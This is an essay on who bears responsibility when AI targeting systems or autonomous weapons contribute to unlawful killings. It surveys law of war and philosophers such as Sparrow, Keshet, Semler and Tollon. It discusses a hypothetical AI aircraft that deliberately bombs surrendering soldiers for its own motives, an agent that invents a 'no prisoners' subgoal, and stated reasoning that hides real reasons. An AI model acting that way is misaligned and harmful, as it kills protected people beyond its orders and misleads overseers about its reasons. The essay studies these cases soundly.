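# AI systems, soldiers and responsibility for life-and-death decisions

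## What makes a soldier or an officer responsible for a decision?

The laws and ethics of war assume that a person makes every decision to use force, and that this person can explain the decision and be blamed or put on trial if it was wrong. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes that assumption harder to sustain. Armed forces use AI systems to find and rank targets, and some weapons can select and attack a target without further human action. Philosophers, lawyers and military officers disagree about who is responsible when such a system contributes to an unlawful killing, and about how much of the decision should be left to a machine.

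Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) describes one of the best-known examples in this debate. An aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, have clearly shown that they want to surrender, and pose no immediate threat. The AI fully understands the situation and the likely consequences, and there is no targeting error or confusion in the orders. It also has reasons for the bombing. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, meant to frighten onlookers, or sought revenge for destroyed robots. None of these reasons would justify the act, and a human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whether we should try the machine, its programmers, the officer who ordered its use, or nobody.

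The surrender case supposes a machine with a great deal of independence. In a more ordinary case, the machine has much less. A targeting system marks a building as an enemy headquarters and proposes a strike, and an officer has one minute to approve or reject it. She approves, and the building turns out to have been full of civilians. Sparrow described a version of this problem in which fighter pilots rely on a display that sorts approaching aircraft into friend and foe. He asked whether we can still hold the pilot responsible when the display is wrong.

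Although much in war goes wrong by accident, Sparrow argues that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility for it treats them "like vermin", and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. He also gives a practical reason, that nobody can prosecute war crimes without a person to prosecute. He objects to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to find a culprit, but he does not demand one for every death.

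### Kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several senses. *Hart on Responsibility* examines the scheme of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who used a story about a drunken sea captain to distinguish four of them: role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. Causal responsibility requires the least. Even a storm can be responsible for a flood, as Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) observes in a summary of the philosopher Nicole Vincent's work on the same distinctions. The officer's approval helped cause the deaths in the building, but so did the system's proposal and perhaps a dirty camera lens.

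Role responsibility means the duties that come with a post. A captain is responsible for the safety of the ship, and the officer on shift is responsible for checking each target. An officer who skips a check has failed in that duty even if no one is killed.

A person is morally responsible for an act when it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. This takes more than causing something to happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. It is doubtful that he deserves blame, even though he caused the explosion.

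Legal responsibility depends on what lawmakers have decided, and a person can be legally responsible without being morally responsible, or the reverse. The legal philosopher Antony Duff gives examples from English law in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009). Someone who carelessly breaks another person's vase deserves some blame but does not commit criminal damage, which requires at least recklessness. Conversely, a person can commit the offence of being "found drunk in any highway" even if police officers carried him into the road.

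Duff also divides holding someone responsible into two stages, which is useful in thinking about the officer. Suppose a driver hits a parked car. The owner does not yet know whether to blame the driver, but expects an explanation and can reasonably object if the driver leaves without giving one. The driver might offer a justification (a child ran into the road, and swerving was the right thing to do) or an excuse (the steering failed, although she had maintained the car properly). Both replies admit that the driver did it. A driver who had lost consciousness in an unforeseeable fit would instead be claiming that the collision was not her act at all.

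The first stage is answerability, which means that others may properly ask a person to give her reasons for an act. The officer at the screen is answerable as soon as the strike goes wrong, before anyone has established a fault. She might begin her answer with "The system was confident", which an investigator may or may not accept. If her answer fails, she becomes accountable, which means that others may properly blame her, sanction her or require her to make good. Duff calls this second stage "liability" in both morals and law. It is clearer to keep that word for a legal duty to pay or to accept punishment, because legal liability can exist without moral fault. Duff mentions an English offence of letting polluting matter into controlled water, which people can commit even when they could not reasonably have known that they were doing so. He thinks such convictions are unjust, but he notes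 the practical argument that having to prove what a defendant knew makes prosecution harder and weakens deterrence.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility. The person must have had control over what she did, and she must have known, or been in a position to know, what she was doing. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces this idea back at least to Aristotle. In Duff's illustration, a visitor who knocks over a valuable vase is not to blame if a running child knocked him into it (no control), or if the owner had just put it behind the door he opened (no knowledge).

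For the officer, control means that she could have stopped the strike by rejecting it. Knowledge is the harder condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things that a blameworthy person plausibly has to be aware of: the act itself under a relevant description, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives to it, though philosophers dispute the last. The officer knew that she was approving a strike on a building, but not that she was approving a strike on civilians, which is the relevant description of her act.

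Ignorance excuses an officer only if it is not her own fault. The encyclopedia's example is a man at a fitness centre who presses a button he takes for a light switch. It starts a treadmill with a woman standing on it, and she breaks her arm. Most of us would excuse him, but not if he had thrown away the instructions unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. An officer who skipped the training on the system's known errors is likewise at fault for her ignorance.

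Some philosophers, among them Michael Zimmerman, conclude from this that far fewer people deserve blame than we suppose. They argue that skipping the training is itself blameworthy only if the officer was aware at the time that she was doing wrong. If she was not, we have to look for an earlier fault that explains her ignorance, and that fault must pass the same test. The argument is strongest if awareness means having the thought consciously in mind, but its opponents have a good reply to this version. A babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, although she was not thinking about the allergy. If that is right, an officer with one minute to decide is responsible for what she had learned but failed to recall, as well as for what she was thinking about.

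Duress affects a person's control over her decision. Under the Rome Statute's *General Principles of Criminal Law*, part of the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a person is not criminally responsible for conduct that results from a threat of imminent death or serious bodily harm, provided she acts necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat and does not intend a greater harm than the one she is trying to escape. The threat may come from circumstances instead of people, so an incoming missile could presumably count. A one-minute deadline would not count by itself, nor would fear of a bad performance report.

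Ignorance and duress are excuses for a particular act by someone we can otherwise blame. Young children are instead exempt, a term philosophers have taken from Gary Watson, because we cannot reasonably demand better of them. Sparrow discusses child soldiers in these terms. They make a wide range of decisions, and their commanders do not fully control them, but they cannot grasp the full moral weight of what they do, so punishing them is out of place. The International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction over anyone who was under 18 at the time of the crime, but this limit on who can stand trial there does not imply that every 17-year-old is beyond blame.

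Philosophers disagree about the more basic question of what makes blame correct. On the older view, facts about the agent come first. Our resentment is accurate if it reflects the fact that she had the relevant abilities and used them badly. P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that philosophers should start instead with the practice, in which people demand goodwill and respect from one another and react with resentment or gratitude to what they get. On a common reading of Strawson, being responsible is simply being someone to whom such reactions are appropriate.

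In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) give the obvious objection to Strawson's order of explanation: if most people began to hold young children morally responsible, the children would not thereby become so. Defenders reply that a reaction has to be fitting as well as common. R. Jay Wallace, for example, argues that the practice contains a standard of fairness by which it can be criticised. That reply seems to me to rely on the agent's abilities after all, since it is hard to say why blaming a toddler is unfair without mentioning what toddlers cannot do. The dispute matters little for the officer, because she has the abilities and the relatives of the dead resent her. The two views differ only for agents whose abilities do not match their effect on our feelings.

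### How an army divides responsibility

Armies deliberately spread responsibility over several people. Under the Rome Statute, a soldier who commits a war crime is individually responsible for it, and so is anyone who orders it or knowingly helps. Following a superior's order is a defence only in narrow conditions.

Commanders are responsible both for their orders and for supervising their subordinates. Command responsibility is a commander's criminal responsibility for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, it applies to a military commander with effective command and control over the forces that commit the crimes, where the crimes result from a failure to control those forces properly. The commander must have known of the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures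 to prevent or repress them or to refer them for prosecution. This "should have known" standard is stricter than the one for civilian superiors, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them. Commanders also have broader duties under the laws of war, and the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that a commander can breach these without committing a war crime that the International Criminal Court could try. Whether any of this applies when the "subordinate" is a machine is a contested legal question.

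The state is also responsible for what its soldiers and officers do. *Responsibility and Reparation* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) gives the customary rule that a state is responsible for violations by its organs, including its armed forces. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes this responsibility as strict and as covering all acts by members of those forces. The state therefore remains responsible even if it shows that it chose and trained its soldiers well.

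Holding one party responsible does not reduce the responsibility of the others. In the case of the screen, the officer is responsible for her approval, and her commander is responsible for putting her there, for her training, and for a procedure that allowed one minute. The state may owe reparation whatever an inquiry finds about either of them. If the pilot in the surrender case were human, the pilot would plainly be guilty, and the only open question would be how much the commander knew. With Sparrow's machine flying instead, it is not obvious who, if anyone, bears the responsibility that the pilot would have had.

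### Kinds of system

A rule-based system follows rules that people wrote, such as an instruction to raise an alarm when an object approaches above a certain speed and sends no friendly signal. An investigator can, at least in principle, find the rule that produced a given result. A learned model gets its behaviour from training on data, so nobody wrote its rules one by one. Nicholas Carroll, writing in 2026 in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, notes that learned models rely on complex statistical patterns and can be opaque even to their designers.

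Other terms describe what an army lets the system do. A decision-support system, such as the officer's targeting system, sorts information or proposes actions and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the definition in the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), its directive on autonomy in weapons. Neither kind of system has to use a learned model. Israel's Harpy drone, which could detect and destroy radar emitters by the early 1990s, arguably meets the American definition.

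A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action, and a human on the loop if a person supervises and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches these terms to two official American categories. "Semi-autonomous" weapons engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, while "operator-supervised" weapons select targets themselves but allow the operator to intervene. The match is inexact because the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a formation of tanks without having to approve each shot at it. The same weapon can also be described in both ways. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, the operator must make the final decision on each engagement.

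None of this vocabulary is settled. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days. A commentary in War on the Rocks objects to any talk of loops because it suggests continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have. The objection is reasonable because nobody supervises an artillery shell in flight, and the human judgement comes before the launch.

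### The advisory-only view

One widely held answer to all this is to keep machines in the position of advisers. Machines may apply human rules to reliable data and propose solutions, and people must understand the proposals and then decide. Spelled out, the advisory-only view makes four demands:

1. People supply the rules that the machine applies.
2. The data to which it applies them are reliable.
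3. The person who receives a proposal understands it well enough to judge it.
4. That person makes the decision.

The view has several apparent strengths. The fourth demand secures control, and the second and third secure knowledge, so one identifiable person meets both classical conditions of blame. The first demand covers bad rules, because somebody wrote or adopted the rule and can be made to defend it. The view also leaves the military hierarchy as it is. Carroll stresses that an inquiry can usually trace an action through the chain of command to a person or a group, and reaches a similar conclusion: "Machines can assist with decisions, but they cannot bear responsibility." Armies would also keep most of what they want from AI, since a tireless system can still search thousands of images and leave only the last step to the officer.

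Official policy is similar but less strict. The Department of Defense requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that trained operators can readily understand the interfaces of the systems it reviews. But its directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, so a weapon could satisfy American policy without meeting the fourth demand.

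Sparrow grants that requiring human approval of every lethal decision would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term, though he expected military pressure to gradually remove the requirement. If this requirement had applied in the surrender case, the aircraft could have reported the column and proposed an attack, but it could not have dropped a bomb until a person agreed. Anyone who agreed with the same information the machine had would be an ordinary war criminal.

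## Does an AI system meet the conditions for moral responsibility?

Sparrow's aircraft bombs the surrendering soldiers without human approval. To be responsible for this as a human pilot would be, the aircraft would have to meet the same conditions. The classical conditions are control and knowledge. The debate about machines has added four more, all disputed: acting on one's own goals, responding to reasons, owning what one does, and being conscious.

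This section compares the soldier with two kinds of machine, a rule-based system and a language-model agent. A language-model agent is a model trained largely on text, connected to tools such as maps, cameras or weapon controls, and given a task that takes many steps. Most of the recent philosophical papers on this question are about language models.

### Soldier, rule-based system and language-model agent

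A soldier has goals of his own. He wants to get home, he may want revenge, and he has adopted some of the army's aims but can still reject them. A rule-based system has only the function its designers gave it. A language-model agent is harder to classify because it can generate intermediate goals that nobody mentioned. If an operator tells it to secure a valley by noon, one of these goals might be to have no prisoners to guard. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of system an "agentic tool", which pursues goals with some independence while people still set its objectives and the conditions of its use. Where the goals come from cannot be the whole test of responsibility, though, because recruits also get most of their military aims from other people.

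*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) divides responding to reasons into three parts. The agent must notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as counting for or against an action, and be able to change its decision in light of them, so that different reasons would have led it to act differently. A soldier who sees a white flag and lowers his rifle does all three. A rule-based system can hold fire at a white flag if somebody wrote that rule, but it may fire on men who surrender by lying face down if nobody wrote a rule for that. A language-model agent is much better suited to unforeseen cases. Given a report that the men are lying down with their weapons stacked behind them, it can classify them as surrendering and recommend holding fire. Philosophers dispute whether it treats the surrender as a reason or only produces the output that usually follows such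 a description.

The rule-based system always gives the same output for the same input, so it could not have done otherwise. Compatibilists, who think that free will can exist even if every event has a sufficient cause, deny that this is enough to make it fail the control condition. For them, control depends on whether the right kind of mechanism produced the act, usually one that responds to reasons. On this view the soldier has control because he would have held his fire if he had seen the flag, and the language-model agent has more control than the rule-based system to the extent that it responds to more of the relevant considerations.

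The soldier also knows what killing is. He may have seen people die, and he fears death himself. A rule-based system represents killing as the value of a variable. A language-model agent can produce much of what we would accept from a person as proof of understanding. According to a list Semler takes from the philosopher Alison Hills, someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in her own words, draw the right conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar case. Current models can write passable answers to tests of all these abilities. Critics reply that a model can write about death without knowing what it is.

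Owning an act means seeing it as something one did and can defend or regret. A soldier does this when he tells a court martial that he gave the order and was wrong. A rule-based system only logs what it did. A language-model agent can write "I approved the strike" and give reasons, but another copy of the model could write the same thing after reading the agent's log. Unless the agent has some memory of its own, its claim to the act is no better than the other copy's.

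Consciousness in this debate means phenomenal consciousness. A state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. Philosophers distinguish this from access consciousness, which requires only that the content of a state is available for uses such as reasoning and memory. Soldiers have both, and few people would say that a simple rule-based program has phenomenal consciousness. Freire and colleagues report two surveys about consciousness in AI systems more generally. In 2020, before ChatGPT, 3.39 per cent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that current systems were conscious, and 82.42 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 1 per cent probability that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, 25 per cent that they would exist by 2034,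 and 70 per cent by 2100. If responsibility requires consciousness, most experts would therefore say that no current machine qualifies.

### Accountable without being responsible

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, wanted to avoid questions about machine minds altogether. They fix a "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features that an observer attends to, before asking whether something is an agent. Their level is roughly what a video camera would record in thirty seconds, according to Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*. At that level an agent needs three properties:

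- interactivity: it responds to its environment by changing its state;
- autonomy: it can also change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Tollon's examples show how broad this definition of agency is. A rock meets none of the conditions, but an email filter that learns its user's preferences qualifies. For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is a moral agent if it can do good or evil. They model morality as a threshold and call an agent good if all its actions respect it and evil if any action violates it. For software the threshold can be a number, which in a weapon might be a limit on expected civilian deaths.

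Floridi and Sanders compare artificial agents to children, whom parents can identify as the source of a wrong without holding them fully responsible for it. They think it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a machine, so they call an artificial source of good or evil "accountable", in an unusual sense of the word. They mean something closer to causal responsibility, with an added moral standard against which an observer can measure the agent's conduct. This kind of accountability can help an air force decide which of its systems to withdraw, but it offers little to the relatives of people those systems have killed.

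Rule-based systems mostly fail the third criterion. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a 2008 reply to Floridi and Sanders, notes that a user may see only flexible behaviour while the designer knows that a fixed table controls all of it. The paper argues that an agent with such a table is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, extends a similar thought to every computer. She objects that a level of abstraction is irrelevant to moral agency if it separates a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it. She then tests computers against a standard account of action, which has five conditions: (1) the agent has an internal mental state, which includes an "intending to act"; (2) there is an outward, bodily event; (3) the internal state causes that event; (4) the event has an effect; and (5) the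 effect is on someone it can help or harm. Computers plausibly meet the last four.

Johnson uses a story about two men to argue that machines fail the first condition. John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires concerning Mary, and each sees a gun within reach. John shoots her and Jack does not. Johnson says the difference is that John formed an intending to act, which she attributes to his freedom. Some people had suggested that neural networks might be free in this sense because their behaviour is not fully determined. Johnson answers that we cannot know whether a machine's indeterminacy resembles the human kind in the way that matters morally.

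Johnson does not conclude that machines are morally neutral. Suppose a landmine kills a child years after a battle. No person was involved at that moment, and neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid the mine intended that death. But their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded under a child's weight, so Johnson says the designer, the artefact and the user acted together. She calls the mine a "moral entity" because people built a disposition to kill into it, but she does not consider it a moral agent. She says the same of a program that learns to break into computers by methods its designer could not predict, since the designer's ignorance only means that he took a risk.

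Johnson's landmine example is the best part of her paper, and it applies easily to modern weapons. Her argument about freedom is weaker. She concludes that computers can never be moral agents, but if we cannot know whether machine indeterminacy is like ours, we should suspend judgement. Tollon also accuses her of circularity for assuming that moral action requires mental states like ours and then excluding machines for lacking them. This is a little harsh, because she took that requirement from the ordinary theory of human action, and Semler, who is on the other side of the debate, also requires beliefs, desires and intentions.

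### Keshet's argument about language models

Johnson wrote long before the present language models, and her argument says little about how any particular system works. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, brings the case up to date. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning and concerns transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Its argument has five steps:

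1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to attribute its actions to itself.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity for self-attributed action.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

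For the first premise, Keshet contrasts a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver's act expresses a commitment, however bad. The premise has to concern what an agent is capable of, since the forgetful babysitter seems blameworthy even though her forgetting expressed no commitment.

The second premise depends on a distinction between two kinds of intentionality, the property of being about something. When a person thinks "there is a dog in the yard", the thought is about the dog and means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. Philosophers call this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer that shows 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake. Keshet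 argues that a commitment must have intrinsic intentionality. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands what would count as keeping it and can later recognise if she has failed.

In the third premise, free will means acting for reasons and regarding the act as one's own. The act need not be uncaused, so a compatibilist can accept the premise.

Keshet's case rests mostly on the fourth condition and draws on two older arguments. John Searle argued in 1980 that manipulating symbols by formal rules is not enough for understanding, and Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that symbols defined only by other symbols never acquire a meaning of their own. Keshet thinks this problem applies to models trained on text, and only slightly less to models that also process images or sound, because text tends to dominate what they produce. On self-attribution, Keshet finds no single point of view in a transformer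 from which it could endorse or disown an output.

### Does sampling rule out choice?

The paper's title refers to how these systems produce text. A model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. With only two options, the probability of each is *e* raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of that quantity for both. Suppose a targeting system must output either "hold" or "attack", and the model gives them scores of 5 and 0. It will output "attack" about 0.7 per cent of the time. An operator can reduce this by lowering the temperature, a number the software divides the scores by before converting them. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "attack" is about 0.005 per cent. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, it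 is zero.

Keshet is right that the random draw is not a choice. If the aircraft attacked because of a 0.7 per cent draw, the attack would be more like a misfire than a decision. Keshet is also right that anyone who thinks a machine is free because its output is unpredictable has confused randomness with authorship. But something may still have been chosen before the draw. A patrol leader who tosses a coin between two safe roads has already decided against the mined one. In the aircraft example, the comparable event would be whatever made the scores come out as 5 and 0, and we can learn nothing about that from the draw. Greedy decoding is a clearer case, because it involves no draw, and Keshet does not think that it makes a model any more responsible.

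So the argument needs a further claim, that producing the scores involves no weighing of reasons. Keshet supports this by arguing that statistical patterns learned from data govern the whole process. Functionalists, who hold that a state counts as a belief or an intention because of its causal role, can answer that people have reasons even though a full description of a brain's cells and chemistry would not mention them. Keshet replies in an appendix that equivalence in input and output does not make a system's states meaningful to it. This works against someone who looks only at behaviour, but functionalists also care about what happens between input and output, and there the evidence is mixed. In an experiment that Freire and colleagues describe, Li and colleagues trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation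 of the board, and its behaviour changed when the researchers altered that representation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models capture only relations among tokens, though it does not show that the board meant anything to the model.

Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. Keshet describes only the stage at which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and says that sampling plays no part in training. Developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs and receives scores for them, so its later behaviour depends partly on how its earlier outputs scored. Keshet could still answer that people or other programs set the scores, so the resulting aims are no more the model's own than before.

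Keshet considers three more objections in the appendix. The first draws on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, as when we say a chess program wants to protect its queen. Keshet answers that a useful prediction does not make the belief meaningful to the program, which seems correct but limited. The second objection comes from compatibilists. Keshet replies that transformers do not recognise reasons as reasons, but this only repeats the fourth premise. The last objection is that models write good moral arguments. Keshet replies that a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, justify breaking them in another, and have no capacity to reconcile the two. Unlike the rest of the argument, this reply is partly a prediction about behaviour, which researchers can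 check.

Keshet has shown that randomness does not make a machine any more of an agent. Whether a transformer lacks agency for other reasons depends on intrinsic intentionality. On that question, Keshet relies mostly on the arguments of Searle and Harnad, which functionalists have never accepted.

### The case for responsible machines

Many philosophers would exclude machines on the simpler ground that they are not conscious. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma (2009) argues that each capacity required for moral agency presupposes consciousness, and that it seems irrational to praise or censure something that is not conscious, however sophisticated its computations.

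Semler's article argues that none of the capacities needed for moral agency requires conscious experience. It defines a moral agent, roughly, as something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for its actions. The first capacity is action. On the standard theory, an action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and these often have no particular feel. A woman who believes that Switzerland is a country feels nothing special in believing it, though the belief explains why she takes her passport to Zurich. The same is true of wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard.

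The next condition is a grasp of moral concepts, and pain is the hardest of these for Semler's argument. A being that had never felt pain would lack the first-person part of the concept, but it could still know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough to know one's obligations, and points out that we use the third-person concept anyway whenever we think about someone else's pain. Semler also argues that responsiveness to reasons requires only that an agent get the morally relevant information and act on it, and that feelings are just one way of getting that information and can mislead.

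Moral understanding is the most difficult step. People who have never been refugees can understand why it matters morally that someone is a refugee, and we can see why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without knowing what its suffering is like. Opponents reply that everyone in these examples has felt something. A person who has known some pain can extend that knowledge to other cases, while a machine would have nothing to extend. Semler concedes that the claim is speculative insofar as no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness, but asks opponents to explain how a little acquaintance with pain could supply an understanding of morality in general. Semler then imagines a being that behaves exactly like a human but feels nothing. It has harmed someone, can explain why that was wrong, and offers compensation. Semler asks why we should not hold this being responsible.

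This seems a fair challenge to anyone who bases responsibility on the abilities to recognise and act on reasons. It will not persuade those who base it on emotional relations between people, as followers of Strawson may, and Semler acknowledges this. Theories of group agency give the challenge some further support, since several philosophers already treat companies as moral agents even though companies feel nothing. However, companies have conscious members, which may limit the comparison with AI systems.

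Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), argues that AI systems could be moral agents in principle, but that existing ones, including language models, have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally. It also finds that they have only minimal moral competence. That second finding, which dates from January 2025, is more vulnerable to technical progress than the first. The thesis also draws a distinction that is useful for military cases, between "deontic" moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, and "responsible" moral agents, who can also bear responsibility for those actions. Semler thinks existing systems are neither.

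Tollon goes much further and argues that a machine could be morally responsible. He starts from the problem of other minds. Nobody can inspect another person's mental states, so we attribute them on the basis of behaviour. If moral agency required verified inner states, humans would fail the test too. He therefore keeps the criteria of Floridi and Sanders, replacing "autonomy" with independence from human control, but drops their restriction on responsibility. He points out that we hold psychopaths responsible even though they may feel no guilt and may not improve under punishment. In his view, a machine could be responsible in the same way, whether or not it could suffer from a penalty. For a military drone, responsibility would mean that a review of its actions found that it should have behaved otherwise.

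We never verify one another's mental states, as Tollon says, but we have better evidence about other people than about language models. Other people have brains and upbringings like ours, so we can reasonably suppose that the same behaviour has similar causes. A model trained on enormous amounts of human writing would produce sentences about guilt and intention whether or not it had either. Tollon's comparison with psychopaths is also doubtful. He admits that their responsibility is contested, and the benefit he describes is that prison keeps them away from others, but we might shut a dangerous dog away for the same reason without blaming it.

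Tollon's test for drones has a related weakness. A lift that falls should also have behaved otherwise. The test excludes the lift by requiring independence and adaptability, but it is not obvious why a machine that meets those requirements should be blamed rather than judged to have malfunctioned. Tollon has given a workable account of when to attribute a harm to a machine rather than to its operator, but a human pilot would also face blame.

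### What tests of current models can show

Some of these disagreements are partly empirical. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 that language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making, and Keshet cites their work as evidence that models do not reliably reason about morality as people do. Such findings bear on whether a system responds to reasons. If its verdict on a strike changed when an officer asked "should we hold?" instead of "should we attack?", something other than the moral reasons would be affecting it. Still, biases affect people too, and we do not excuse a soldier because the wording of a question influenced him. Only a severe bias would be evidence that a system does not respond to reasons at all.

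A model's good answers to moral questions are also weaker evidence of moral competence than they seem. When a person makes a good moral judgement, we attribute it to an underlying competence. Freire and colleagues discuss work by Haas and colleagues on why this inference is unsafe for language models. A model may be reproducing patterns from its training data rather than reasoning about the problem. Moral judgement also requires weighing many considerations at once and ignoring irrelevant ones. And a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, whereas a person usually has one fairly stable outlook.

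The first of these difficulties is especially serious in the surrender case, because many manuals and textbooks state the prohibition on attacking people who have surrendered. A model that condemns the bombing may only be repeating them. A better test would use an unfamiliar form of surrender, vary one detail at a time, and record whether the answer changes when, and only when, it should. For instance, the answer should depend on where the soldiers' weapons are but not on the soldiers' nationality.

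Answerability requires that a model's stated reasons be its real ones, and the same method can test whether they are. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but these steps may not give the real reasons for the answer. Freire and colleagues mention research suggesting that the steps are sometimes counterproductive. They also mention an interpretation that the steps often reflect noisy reasoning influenced by memory. If changing the prisoners' nationality reversed the decision while the written reasons still mentioned only military necessity, those reasons would not explain the decision. Experiments like the one with Othello could go further. If researchers found an internal representation of "these men have surrendered", they could alter it and see whether the decision changed.

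Tests can therefore provide evidence about reasons, control in the compatibilist's sense, part of ownership, and knowledge as far as it consists in abilities like those on Hills's list. An agent that could identify its past decisions months later, defend them consistently, and act differently after admitting a fault would have more of what we expect from a responsible person than one that could not. Keshet would want to know whether those decisions meant anything to the agent, which behaviour alone cannot show. Behaviour alone cannot establish consciousness either, because a model trained on human writing should be able to produce text about inner experience whether or not it has any.

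### Who or what bombed the prisoners?

Floridi and Sanders would count the aircraft in the surrender case as a moral agent if it interacts, changes its own state and learns. They would say that it did evil by crossing the threshold but is not responsible, so blaming it would be as ridiculous as blaming any other machine.

Johnson would deny that the aircraft acted alone. Its designers built it to select targets and an officer sent it out, so the bombing was the joint work of designer, aircraft and user. The designers and the officer would still have a part in the bombing even though none of them foresaw it, as in the landmine case.

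If the aircraft runs on a transformer, Keshet's argument implies that it is not morally responsible and that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. But Sparrow stipulated that the aircraft fully understands the situation and has motives, perhaps even revenge. If these words mean what they mean for a human pilot, the aircraft has intrinsic intentionality and Keshet's fourth premise is false of it. If they describe only how the aircraft functions, Keshet would say that it didn't understand or avenge anything.

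On Semler's account, Sparrow's imagined aircraft could be fully responsible even if it felt nothing, provided it had moral understanding and acted for reasons it could have rejected. An aircraft controlled by a present language model would not even have acted wrongly, because it would be incapable of intentional action, which Semler thinks wrongdoing requires. The bombing would still be terrible, but any wrong would be in what people did.

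On Tollon's theory, both aircraft could be responsible if they operated independently enough and a review found that they should not have fired. His is the only one of these theories under which a present-day system could be responsible for the deaths, because it drops the requirement that the system be able to appreciate what it did wrong.

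## Could a machine be blamed or punished?

Tollon considers a drone responsible if a review finds that it should have behaved otherwise. Sparrow, by contrast, thinks that blaming someone is appropriate only if punishing them would be too, so we can hold a machine responsible only if we can at least imagine punishing it.

Sparrow tries to imagine how a machine could be punished. A military machine with goals of its own might earn wages, which a court could dock for minor offences. For worse ones, the court could lock the machine up, restrict it through its programming, or send shocks through the sensors that register damage. After a war crime, it could order the machine's destruction. Sparrow accepts that these measures might satisfy a wish for revenge. But he assumes that, on the most plausible accounts of punishment, the offender must suffer, and he finds it hard to imagine that a machine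 would.

The suffering must also be of a kind that moves us. Relatives of the dead would not be satisfied to hear that the machine's gears lack oil, or that it can no longer go online to play chess. Sparrow imagines that we punish the machine and later discover that another aircraft dropped the bomb. If the punishment had been real, we would think we had seriously wronged the machine and owed it compensation.

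If a machine could suffer in this way, we would grieve at its death and have duties towards it. Sending it into battle would then defeat one of the reasons armies want robots, which is to fight without risking soldiers' lives. Sparrow's dilemma is therefore that a machine either cannot suffer, and so cannot be responsible, or can suffer, and then its loss matters as much as a soldier's. He doubts that any machine will ever suffer, and adds that superhuman skill in battle would not bring a machine any closer to being able to.

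The dilemma is less damaging than it looks, because there are reasons to build such weapons besides sparing soldiers. *Punishing Robots*, a reply to Sparrow, mentions greater precision, which could save civilians. The suffering condition is harder to assess. We still blame a soldier who murders prisoners and dies an hour later, though he is beyond punishment. Sparrow can answer that a court could have punished him if he had lived. Even so, the example suggests that we can blame someone we cannot punish. It remains unclear whether we could blame a being like the one Semler imagines, which understood its crime and felt nothing.

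### Machine guilt

Most of Sparrow's critics look for a person to hold responsible. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, argues instead that we could hold the robot responsible and that we might have reason to punish it.

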